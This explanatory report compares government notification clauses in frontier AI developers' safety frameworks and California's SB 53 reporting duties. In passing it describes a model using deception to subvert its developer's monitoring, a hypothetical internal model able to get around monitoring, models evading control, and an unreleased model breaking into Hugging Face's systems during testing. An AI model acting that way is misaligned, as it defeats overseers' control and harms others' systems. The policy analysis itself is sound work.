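# Government notification clauses in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

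## Safety frameworks and the promise to tell a government

A government notification clause is a sentence in an AI company's safety framework that commits the company to inform a government under stated conditions, for example when one of its models proves able to help people make weapons. A safety framework is a published document in which the company explains how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do at set levels of danger. The companies that write them are mostly frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. (Each law on the subject has its own legal test for who counts as one.)

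A frontier developer tests a model before the public can use it, so its staff are usually the first to learn that the model has a dangerous ability, and for a while they may be the only people who know. A government can find out by testing the model itself, requiring the company to report, or relying on the company's promise to tell it. In the United States, a federal reporting requirement for the largest models ended in January 2025, and notification has since depended mostly on company promises and state laws.

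The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, traces the idea partly to nuclear energy, finance and national security, where managers already separated ordinary risks from those needing exceptional precautions. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept in 2023.

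### A model tested for help with biological weapons

To find out whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a developer's testers give it problems an attacker would face, such as finding equipment or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. They may also run an uplift study, which compares how far two groups without specialist training get on a set of tasks, one using the model and the other using only other resources. One test rarely settles the question, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) advises developers to judge on several kinds of evidence together.

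The testers then compare the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company defined in advance and at which its framework calls for stronger protection. Most published thresholds for biology depend on whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with what they could do without the model.

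Nobody has fixed what "significant" means in that formula, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers have to use their own judgement. The point of comparison also varies. In May 2025 Anthropic measured a model's help against the online resources of 2023, OpenAI measured it against the tools of 2021, and Amazon and Meta measured it against whatever was publicly available at the time. If the baseline moves, each new model can look like a small step beyond the last one even while the total help available to a novice keeps growing. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, and even if both companies had promised to tell a government about crossings, only the first would have to give notice.

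If a model reaches a capability threshold, the framework calls for safeguards that limit misuse, theft of the model's weights, and harmful actions by the model itself. Weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. For biological risks, the safeguards might include filters that block dangerous answers, closer checks on who gets access, and tighter security around the weights. All twelve frameworks that METR compared describe safeguards for deployment, and eleven cover the security of weights. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development.

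### From test result to release

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's staff describe a model's abilities in a Capabilities Report and its protections in a Safeguards Report, and that both inform the decision to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

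Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed a similar order: a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment, a capability decision, then safeguards. It also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report suspected breaches. Anthropic has since restructured the policy. The version effective from July 8, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on periodic Risk Reports and their review by outsiders.

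A company could notify a government at any point along this path, and what the government would learn depends on when it is notified.

| Stage | What the company knows | What a notice would tell a government |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | The size of the training run; abilities are still a forecast | A more powerful model is on its way |
| Test results | Evidence of abilities, often mixed | The model may have a dangerous capability |
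| Executives' decision | The company's own conclusion on the threshold | The model has crossed it, or the company cannot rule that out |
| Stronger safeguards | Which protections exist and how they fared in testing | What stands between the capability and its misuse |
| Release | Who will have access | How many people can now try to misuse the model |

Earlier notice gives a government more time and more options to respond, but it is also more likely to be a false alarm. The stage at which notice is required also determines who decides whether it is due. If a clause takes effect only when executives decide that a model has crossed a threshold, a company that judges ambiguous results to fall just short of it does not have to notify the government, even though the same results might have worried an outside expert.

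A model's release is a poor trigger for notifying a government in the most serious cases. OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. This is because thieves could take the weights and OpenAI's staff may already be using the model. A government notified only of releases would not learn about a Critical model that OpenAI kept internal.

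### Advance notice and incident report

A company gives advance notice when it tells a government about a capability before any harm has occurred. In the biological example, the developer might tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, that an unreleased model gave novices significant help and that it will delay release until the filters are ready.

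An incident report tells the authorities about an event that has already happened, such as an intruder breaking into the developer's network and copying the model's weights. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* gives unauthorized access to model weights as an example of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report in California, though the statute attaches further conditions.

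Anyone drafting a rule can set a deadline that runs from the date of an event, but a capability has no date until somebody in the company decides that the evidence is strong enough, and that person has reasons to wait. Some cases are both events and new evidence of what a model can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that models under evaluation reached the systems of real organisations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

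### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Companies first promised to share such information with governments in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a list of voluntary commitments at the White House. The fact sheet is in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) on AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. OpenAI posted the full list in *Moving AI governance forward*. It commits the companies to "work toward information sharing" with one another and with governments on subjects including "dangerous or emergent capabilities".

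The July 2023 commitment was weak as a notification clause because it had no triggering event, no deadline and no named office to receive the information. The companies agreed to set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" the sharing of information, and to engage with governments "as appropriate". PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted at the time that the commitments left open who would hold the companies to account. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), made the sharing subject to privacy law, regulations and contracts. The July commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version applied to any model more powerful than the same company's previous best, which brought in developers some way behind the leaders.

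The next round came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies have joined since. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Many of the current frameworks come from this agreement.

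Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies are to seek their home governments' views on thresholds "as appropriate" and share with them, again "as appropriate", details too sensitive to publish. Each company must also explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models, "if at all". When a model reaches a threshold, the text covers whether work may continue but includes no duty to tell anyone. The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so other countries where people use the model have no claim on the information under the agreement, however exposed they may be.

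### The reporting rule under Executive Order 14110

Between those two rounds of promises, the United States government moved to make reporting mandatory. In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from AI developers within 90 days (Federal Register, 2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence.

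The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, what the order called dual-use foundation models, which were broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

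Developers had to provide, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training activities, with the physical and digital protections around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour, together with any measures taken in response.

Until federal guidance on testing existed, those results had to include any tests of whether the model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, along with tests of hacking ability and self-replication. If its model was large enough, the developer in the biological example would have had to hand over its findings whatever they showed, even if no executive had concluded that the model had crossed a threshold. The size test was simple but crude, because computing power is easy to measure but only loosely tied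 to danger.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent reporting schedule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report every quarter on large training runs planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau would treat the answers as confidential. It estimated that between zero and fifteen companies were above the thresholds, and said the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

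The proposal had no separate, faster duty to report alarming test results, which matter most for advance notice. A company that found one just after answering a round of questions could have waited about three months, until the next round, to report it.

The bureau never finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported an immediate halt to the sharing of safety test results. The requirement had been in effect until that day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), but the public knew little about how the confidential exchanges had worked, so it is hard to say whether any report under the rule changed what the government did.

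### Why promises and state laws were left to do the work

The federal reporting duty had rested on an executive order, and Congress had passed no statute requiring the same reports, so the next president could end the duty without Congress. The companies' own commitments stayed in place. The companies had said their 2023 commitments would last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and federal regulation had briefly covered some of them.

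The federal government has since preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine new models chosen for their hacking ability for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and said Congress could still make testing mandatory. According to *AI Regulation in Development?*, by the law firm Haug Partners, the draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to report safety incidents. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still described federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary", with binding rules in state law and industry-specific regulation.

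States had room to act because Congress declined in July 2025 to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. California's law on frontier developers took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York has also passed one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, both laws draw on the companies' frameworks, as does the European Union's regime. The federal government has resisted the state laws through a December 2025 executive order, which created a task force to challenge them in court and attached conditions to some federal funds.

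Legal requirements now overlap with developers' voluntary commitments. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the California and EU rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach. However, California mainly requires developers to report critical safety incidents. American governments still depend largely on what each company chooses to write in its framework for advance notice of a dangerous capability, and the company can rewrite it.

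## What each developer has promised

The wording of a notification clause determines how much a government will hear and how soon. The most important parts are how firmly the company commits to giving notice, what triggers the notice, who receives it, when it is due, what it must contain, and what excuses the company from sending it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ on nearly all of these, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise, which was the firmest of the three.

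### Anthropic's promise of 2025

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. In early 2025 all its models were at ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 adds stronger protections against persistent misuse and against theft of model weights by criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. In section 7.2 of version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, Anthropic promised that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" whenever one of its models needs more protection than ASL-2 provides. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month. The promise probably dates from the policy's October 2024 rewrite, because the change log for the two later versions doesn't mention it.

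Anthropic's phrase "will notify" is strong because an outsider could tell whether the company kept its promise just by knowing whether it sent a notice.

The notice requirement can apply even if Anthropic has not concluded that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's testers have to show that the model is far enough below each capability threshold, and if they can't, the company acts as though the model had crossed it. A model with ambiguous test results could therefore require ASL-3, and with it a notice. Anthropic expected this, and noted that it might spend a long time unable to rule out the risk from models that had not been shown to be close to a threshold.

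Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision, which involves a good deal of judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

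Anthropic's 2025 thresholds also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and automated AI research, not hacking. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating that might need ASL-3 protections. A model with dangerous hacking skills would have required notice only if Anthropic decided, case by case, to give it stronger protections.

Read literally, the clause applies to every new model that needs ASL-3, so notices could have become routine. But it has no separate trigger for a model later found to need ASL-4, the level Anthropic expected to require for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. If a government already knew that the model needed more than ASL-2, the clause would not have required Anthropic to notify it again, although the second finding would be far more serious.

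Anthropic could choose any "relevant" US government body to notify, such as CAISI, a security agency or a department that works on biological defence. Notifying one would fulfil the promise, even if that body did not pass the warning on. Anthropic promised less to other governments. It planned to share its confidential list of worrying weapons capabilities with organisations such as AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries set up to study advanced AI. An institute could learn from the list what Anthropic was testing for, but not what any particular model could do.

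Anthropic's government notification clause has no deadline, although Anthropic set times for other steps in the same policy. Testing and the decision on capabilities should ideally finish within about a month. Executives must reapprove the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Before deploying a model, they must share their decision and the report behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic could have notified the government before deployment or months after release and kept its promise either way.

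Anthropic's notification clause does not specify what a notification must contain. One sentence telling an official that a new model needed ASL-3 would have been enough. A footnote to a neighbouring commitment is more specific about what would be shared, but less firm. Anthropic had promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports whenever it deployed a model. Footnote 18 covers models that Anthropic does not release publicly but continues to train or deploys only in a limited way. For such models, Anthropic "currently" expected that it would "likely" share evaluation details with a relevant US government entity instead of publishing them.

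Anthropic's main clause firmly promises a notice, but no details. The footnote covers evaluation details, which would be much more useful to an agency. It also applies to models that outsiders have no other way to learn about, whether or not they need ASL-3. But the footnote hedges twice in one sentence, so Anthropic could have shared nothing without breaking its word.

The main clause has no exceptions to Anthropic's commitment to give notice, even for trade secrets or cases where telling the government would not help. However, Anthropic could remove the trigger by lowering its own safeguards, because a model that no longer required more than ASL-2 would no longer require notice. It reserved the right to lower them if another developer passed a capability threshold without comparable protections and created a serious risk for the world, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the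 risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate, but it would not necessarily have to tell officials about its own model.

Anthropic's policy sets no penalty for failing to notify the government. The company promised to have outsiders review about once a year whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments, but it did not specify which ones they would check.

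### Anthropic's policy after the 2026 rewrite

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from July 8, 2026, has no government notification clause. Anthropic most likely removed the clause in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24. That version was a comprehensive rewrite, and Anthropic described the April and May updates as narrower. The removal does not appear in the summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3 on the company's policy page, as updated on May 26. The page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0.

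The newer policy relies mainly on publication, through Risk Reports that Anthropic says quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and refined how Anthropic updates its account of a model's risks between regular reports. The policy also provides for sharing findings on novel chemical and biological threats with policymakers.

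In some ways this gives governments more than the old clause did. A Risk Report must contain an argument about risk, whereas a notice under the 2025 clause could have been almost empty. Outside experts can criticise the report, and officials in London or Brussels can read it as easily as those in Washington.

Anthropic's public reports are a weaker warning than the notice required by the 2025 clause. Anyone who wants to misuse the model can read a public report on the same day as officials, so Anthropic has good reason to leave out the technical details that an agency would find most useful. The 2025 clause also tied notice to a finding about a particular model, while the reports come out periodically, with updates in between under rules that Anthropic sets.

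Sharing findings with policymakers could fill part of this gap, because Anthropic can do it in private. But it concerns novel threats, while the old trigger also covered help with known weapons, which is the more likely danger from a novice. The term "policymakers" is also loose, since it can include legislators and advisers who have no power to respond to an emergency. Anthropic had already said in the introduction to its 2025 policy, which also promised notice, that it would continue to share its findings with policymakers.

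### Google DeepMind's conditions

Google DeepMind has a notification clause in section 5.2 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In version 3.1, published on April 17, the clause applies if Google assesses that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), its name for its main capability thresholds, and the model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so will make frontier AI safer.

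Google's commitment is only an aim, so telling nobody would not by itself break it. To show that Google had broken it, an outsider would need to know what its managers had intended.

The word "unmitigated" narrows the clause even more than the verb does. Suppose Google's testers find that a model has reached the CCL for CBRN because it gives people with modest resources enough help with biological weapons to add to expected harm at a severe scale. Google would then develop and test safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would review the result before any general release.

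If that body accepts the safety case, Google has judged the risk mitigated and can release the model. If the body rejects the case, Google withholds the model, and the public is in little danger unless somebody steals the weights. Either way, Google could follow its framework exactly without the clause ever applying.

Google's clause would more plainly apply if safeguards failed after release or someone stole the model's weights. By then the danger would already have reached the public, and the notice would be closer to an incident report than to advance notice. The clause could also be read more broadly, so that a model counts as an unmitigated risk from the day it reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) until its safeguards are ready. That reading would give governments an early warning, but Google assesses whether the risk is unmitigated and material, and the clause does not require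 it to adopt the broader reading.

Google can also consider other companies' models when it judges how much risk remains. If a rival has already released a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards, the framework treats the extra risk from Google's model as probably low. The second company to reach a dangerous capability may therefore have less to report than the first. A government might judge the risk differently, since a second company with the capability adds another set of weights to protect and another group of users to watch.

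Section 5.2 does not mention Google's two earlier warning signs. Crossing an alert threshold means that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. A Tracked Capability Level, introduced in version 3.1, marks a lower level of ability that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Google responds to both through its own risk process, bringing in outside experts as needed. Elsewhere, Google writes that it "may engage relevant external actors, including governments" where appropriate, but it does not commit to doing so.

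Google's clause is broader than Anthropic's was in two respects. Google's CCLs cover cyber attacks and harmful manipulation as well as CBRN weapons and AI research, so a dangerous hacking ability can count towards the trigger. The recipients are "appropriate government authorities", which need not be American, so Google could notify British or European officials. It could also decide that only one government was appropriate. The clause has no deadline.

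Google gives the most detail about what a notice of a dangerous capability might contain:

- characteristics of the model that bear on the risk;
- evaluation results, including how Google designed the tests and checked that they were robust;
- plans for mitigation, and how Google expects them to reduce the risk.

An official who received all of this would know what the model could do, how Google had found out and what the company planned to do next. But the information only "may" include these items, where appropriate, and subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary or sensitive information. Some of these limits are sensible, because test results about weapons could help an attacker if an agency lost them. Others protect Google's commercial interests. The framework does not rank the two, and Google could cite either as a reason for sending very little.

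### OpenAI's two frameworks

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, contains no general promise to notify a government. None of its steps for reviewing a model and choosing safeguards includes telling officials. Even a finding that a model has reached the Critical level in one of the three tracked kinds of ability leads only to internal action, with OpenAI promising to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

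Under OpenAI's framework, governments would mostly find out when the public does. For major deployments, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations of each tracked capability and the reasoning behind its decision to deploy, with redactions where necessary. It also promised to publish information about safeguards for any model beyond the High threshold, and to acknowledge publicly if it relaxed its safeguards because a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without them.

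OpenAI's closest equivalent to a notification clause concerns nuclear and radiological weapons. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or speed up work on a nuclear one without detection, OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". This consultation would serve as notice, since it would be hard to consult officials about such a model without telling them what it could do.

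OpenAI treats nuclear weapons differently because much of the knowledge needed to build a working one is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk on its own. The framework has no equivalent provision for biological weapons and hacking, where OpenAI can run its own tests. OpenAI also lists closer contact with law enforcement among its possible safeguards, as Anthropic did in 2025, but such contact would normally concern a user trying to cause harm, not a discovery about what a model can do.

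OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, does deal with reports to authorities, but section 2.6 covers only incidents. After investigating an incident, OpenAI analyses whether the law requires a report and considers whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under its voluntary commitments. If the incident is reportable, OpenAI "will gather relevant information" for reporting to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines".

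The commitment in section 2.6 is firmly worded, but legislation determines which incidents OpenAI must report, to which authorities and how quickly. The section therefore gives governments little that they could not already demand, apart from the possibility that OpenAI will decide to contact them voluntarily.

The same document divides dangerous abilities into tiers, and the upper two for biology and hacking closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, much as Anthropic's policy required in 2025. But section 2.6 does not oblige OpenAI to notify anyone when a model reaches a tier. OpenAI (2026) left practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework, so a voluntary promise of advance notice would belong there, but the framework doesn't contain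 one.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

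The 2025 version was evidently still in use two weeks later. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, it linked to the page that had introduced that version. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues later that month. An internal process can help a company notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't entitle any outside authority to be told about it.

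On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for documenting safety before a training run continues, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, has a section on incident response and disclosure. The rewrite of its framework gives OpenAI an opportunity to require government notification at the Critical threshold, where it would matter most.

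### The shared minimum for other developers

Other developers have at least promised to share information with governments. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The chip maker NVIDIA and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, joined later. The signatories agreed to give their home governments, "as appropriate", details too sensitive to publish.

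As written, this promise covers more than a threshold clause because it does not depend on a finding that a model is dangerous. It could cover a worrying but inconclusive test result. But no event triggers the promise and it sets no deadline, so it is hard to tell when a company has broken it.

Because these developers would notify their home governments, the same discovery would also go to different governments depending on who made it. Mistral would tell France, Naver would tell South Korea, Cohere would tell Canada and G42 would tell the United Arab Emirates.

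Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen signatories, which did not include Alibaba or DeepSeek. Its home government is China's, so an American or European agency could get advance notice of a dangerous Chinese model through this agreement only if the Chinese government chose to pass it on.

### An unreleased model under each text

The differences in wording matter most for a model that the public cannot yet use. For example, a developer might discover that such a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, roughly the ability that led OpenAI to rate Astra as Critical.

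Anthropic's 2025 policy had no threshold for hacking ability, so that ability alone would not have required notice. Anthropic would probably have shared its evaluation details anyway, if it had followed the expectation it stated in footnote 18. Google's clause would apply only if Google judged that a model behind Google's own security posed an unmitigated risk to the public. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would call for the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but not to notify a government. Its Frontier Governance Framework would require a report only if the model had also been involved in a reportable incident. OpenAI's public announcement about Astra was voluntary.

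The results differ in the biological example. If ordinary testing could not rule out that an unreleased model gave novices significant help, Anthropic's 2025 clause would have required notice, with no exceptions. Anthropic has since withdrawn that clause. Neither Google's clause nor OpenAI's frameworks would clearly require notice.

Only Anthropic's 2025 clause and Google's 2026 clause promise notice of a dangerous capability in general terms. Neither names an agency or sets a deadline. OpenAI's incident clause doesn't name an agency either, and it mentions only deadlines set by law. The table compares the three companies' clauses with the Seoul agreement.

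| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025; absent from version 3.4) | Google, version 3.1 (2026) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Seoul commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "will notify" | "aim to share" | "will gather" information for reporting | Share |
| Trigger | A model needs stronger protections than ASL-2 | A model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | An incident that OpenAI determines to be reportable | No event; covers details too sensitive to publish |
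| Recipient | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | "appropriate government authorities" | "appropriate authorities" | The company's home government |
| Deadline | None | None | Whatever the law requires | None |
| Content | Not specified; evaluation details likely for undeployed models | May include model information, evaluation results and mitigation plans | Relevant information from the investigation and remediation | The unpublished details |
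| Conditions that excuse silence | None | Sharing would not make frontier AI safer; limits for confidentiality, security and proprietary information | The incident is not reportable | Sharing is not "appropriate" |

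## Reporting duties in California and New York

California and New York both require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and require the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of some of their risk assessments. Neither state requires a developer to report a dangerous capability as soon as it finds one. The laws still affect advance notice, because the summaries can cover models the public has never used, and each state can seek fines from a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

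Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. He described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York has since adopted most of its definitions word for word.

### Who has to report in California

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same figure President Biden's 2023 order used. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the limit by training in stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun training one, so a company can have duties before it finishes its first frontier model.

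A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a framework and send risk summaries to Cal OES (the Governor's Office of Emergency Services), and only large ones can be fined under SB 53.

The computing threshold excludes very capable models trained with less computing power, even if their developer has other models above it. The legislature encouraged but did not require companies to report incidents involving such models. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

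### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition of a critical safety incident depends on another term, catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

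- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded risks from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

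SB 53 then lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception does not count.

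The theft of a model's weights would therefore not be reportable under the first heading until somebody was hurt. Only the fourth heading covers events that have harmed nobody, so it is the only one that could give the state a warning. But it covers a model's actions, not its capabilities, so if testers found that a model gave novices significant help with a biological weapon, that finding by itself would not be an incident under any heading.

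This result is odd because legislators wrote at the start of the bill that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but the reporting duty they enacted begins only after an incident.

### Deadlines and contents

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The law doesn't define "discovering", so a company could argue that the period starts when its investigation ends rather than when an engineer first notices something wrong.

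A developer has only 24 hours to tell an authority if it finds that such an incident puts anyone in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. The authority must be "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be Cal OES. A health department might be the right choice after the release of a pathogen, and the FBI after a cyberattack on a hospital. A developer that has alerted the police should most likely still file with Cal OES, because the 15-day duty covers any critical safety incident.

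The 24-hour rule has two weaknesses. It applies only to critical safety incidents, so a frightening test result does not trigger it. It also ends with the words "as required by law", which a developer might read as limiting it to disclosures that another law already requires.

The report itself is short. The form must ask for:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
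- a short, plain description;
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

SB 53 doesn't expressly require an incident report to include the model's name, the cause, the number of people affected or the steps the developer has taken, although it would be hard to write a useful description without some of these. A developer that learns more later "may" amend the report but doesn't have to.

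Members of the public can also report incidents, so an outside researcher who sees a model deceive its developer can report it. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It receives both, along with the risk summaries, through one portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The page repeats the legislature's categories without interpreting them and refers readers to the bill.

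### Summaries of risk from internal use

The provision closest to advance notice applies only to large developers. They must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing.

A company may have to report a risk to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) even if no one has been hurt and the model is not on sale. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, and its assessors conclude that the model could get around the company's monitoring and cause a catastrophe. The company would have to send Cal OES a summary of that assessment, even if it never planned to release the model.

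SB 53's summary requirement covers only risk from internal use, while the law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers development, storage and deployment. An unreleased model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might pose little danger while only the company's own staff can use it. Its developer could reasonably leave this capability out of the summary, because the danger would come from outsiders who use the model after release or steal its weights. A government would most want time to prepare for those cases.

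A company that made an alarming discovery the day after sending a summary could normally wait about three months to report it, as under the 2024 federal proposal. Unlike that proposal, SB 53 gives officials no express power to ask questions, and it doesn't entitle them to see the full assessment behind a summary. It also lets developers decide the length and contents of their summaries.

Cal OES may not be able to pass the warning on, either. SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES and the state attorney general to send incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. It doesn't expressly allow this for the summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

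Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. Officials can read these summaries, but they may learn of a capability no earlier than the public does.

Under SB 53, some employees can warn the government even if the company does not. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. They don't have to wait for an incident, so they can report some capability findings that the company itself doesn't have to disclose.

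### When a framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires each large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. The ten subjects do not include telling a government that a model has crossed a threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to describe whether and how they manage these risks.

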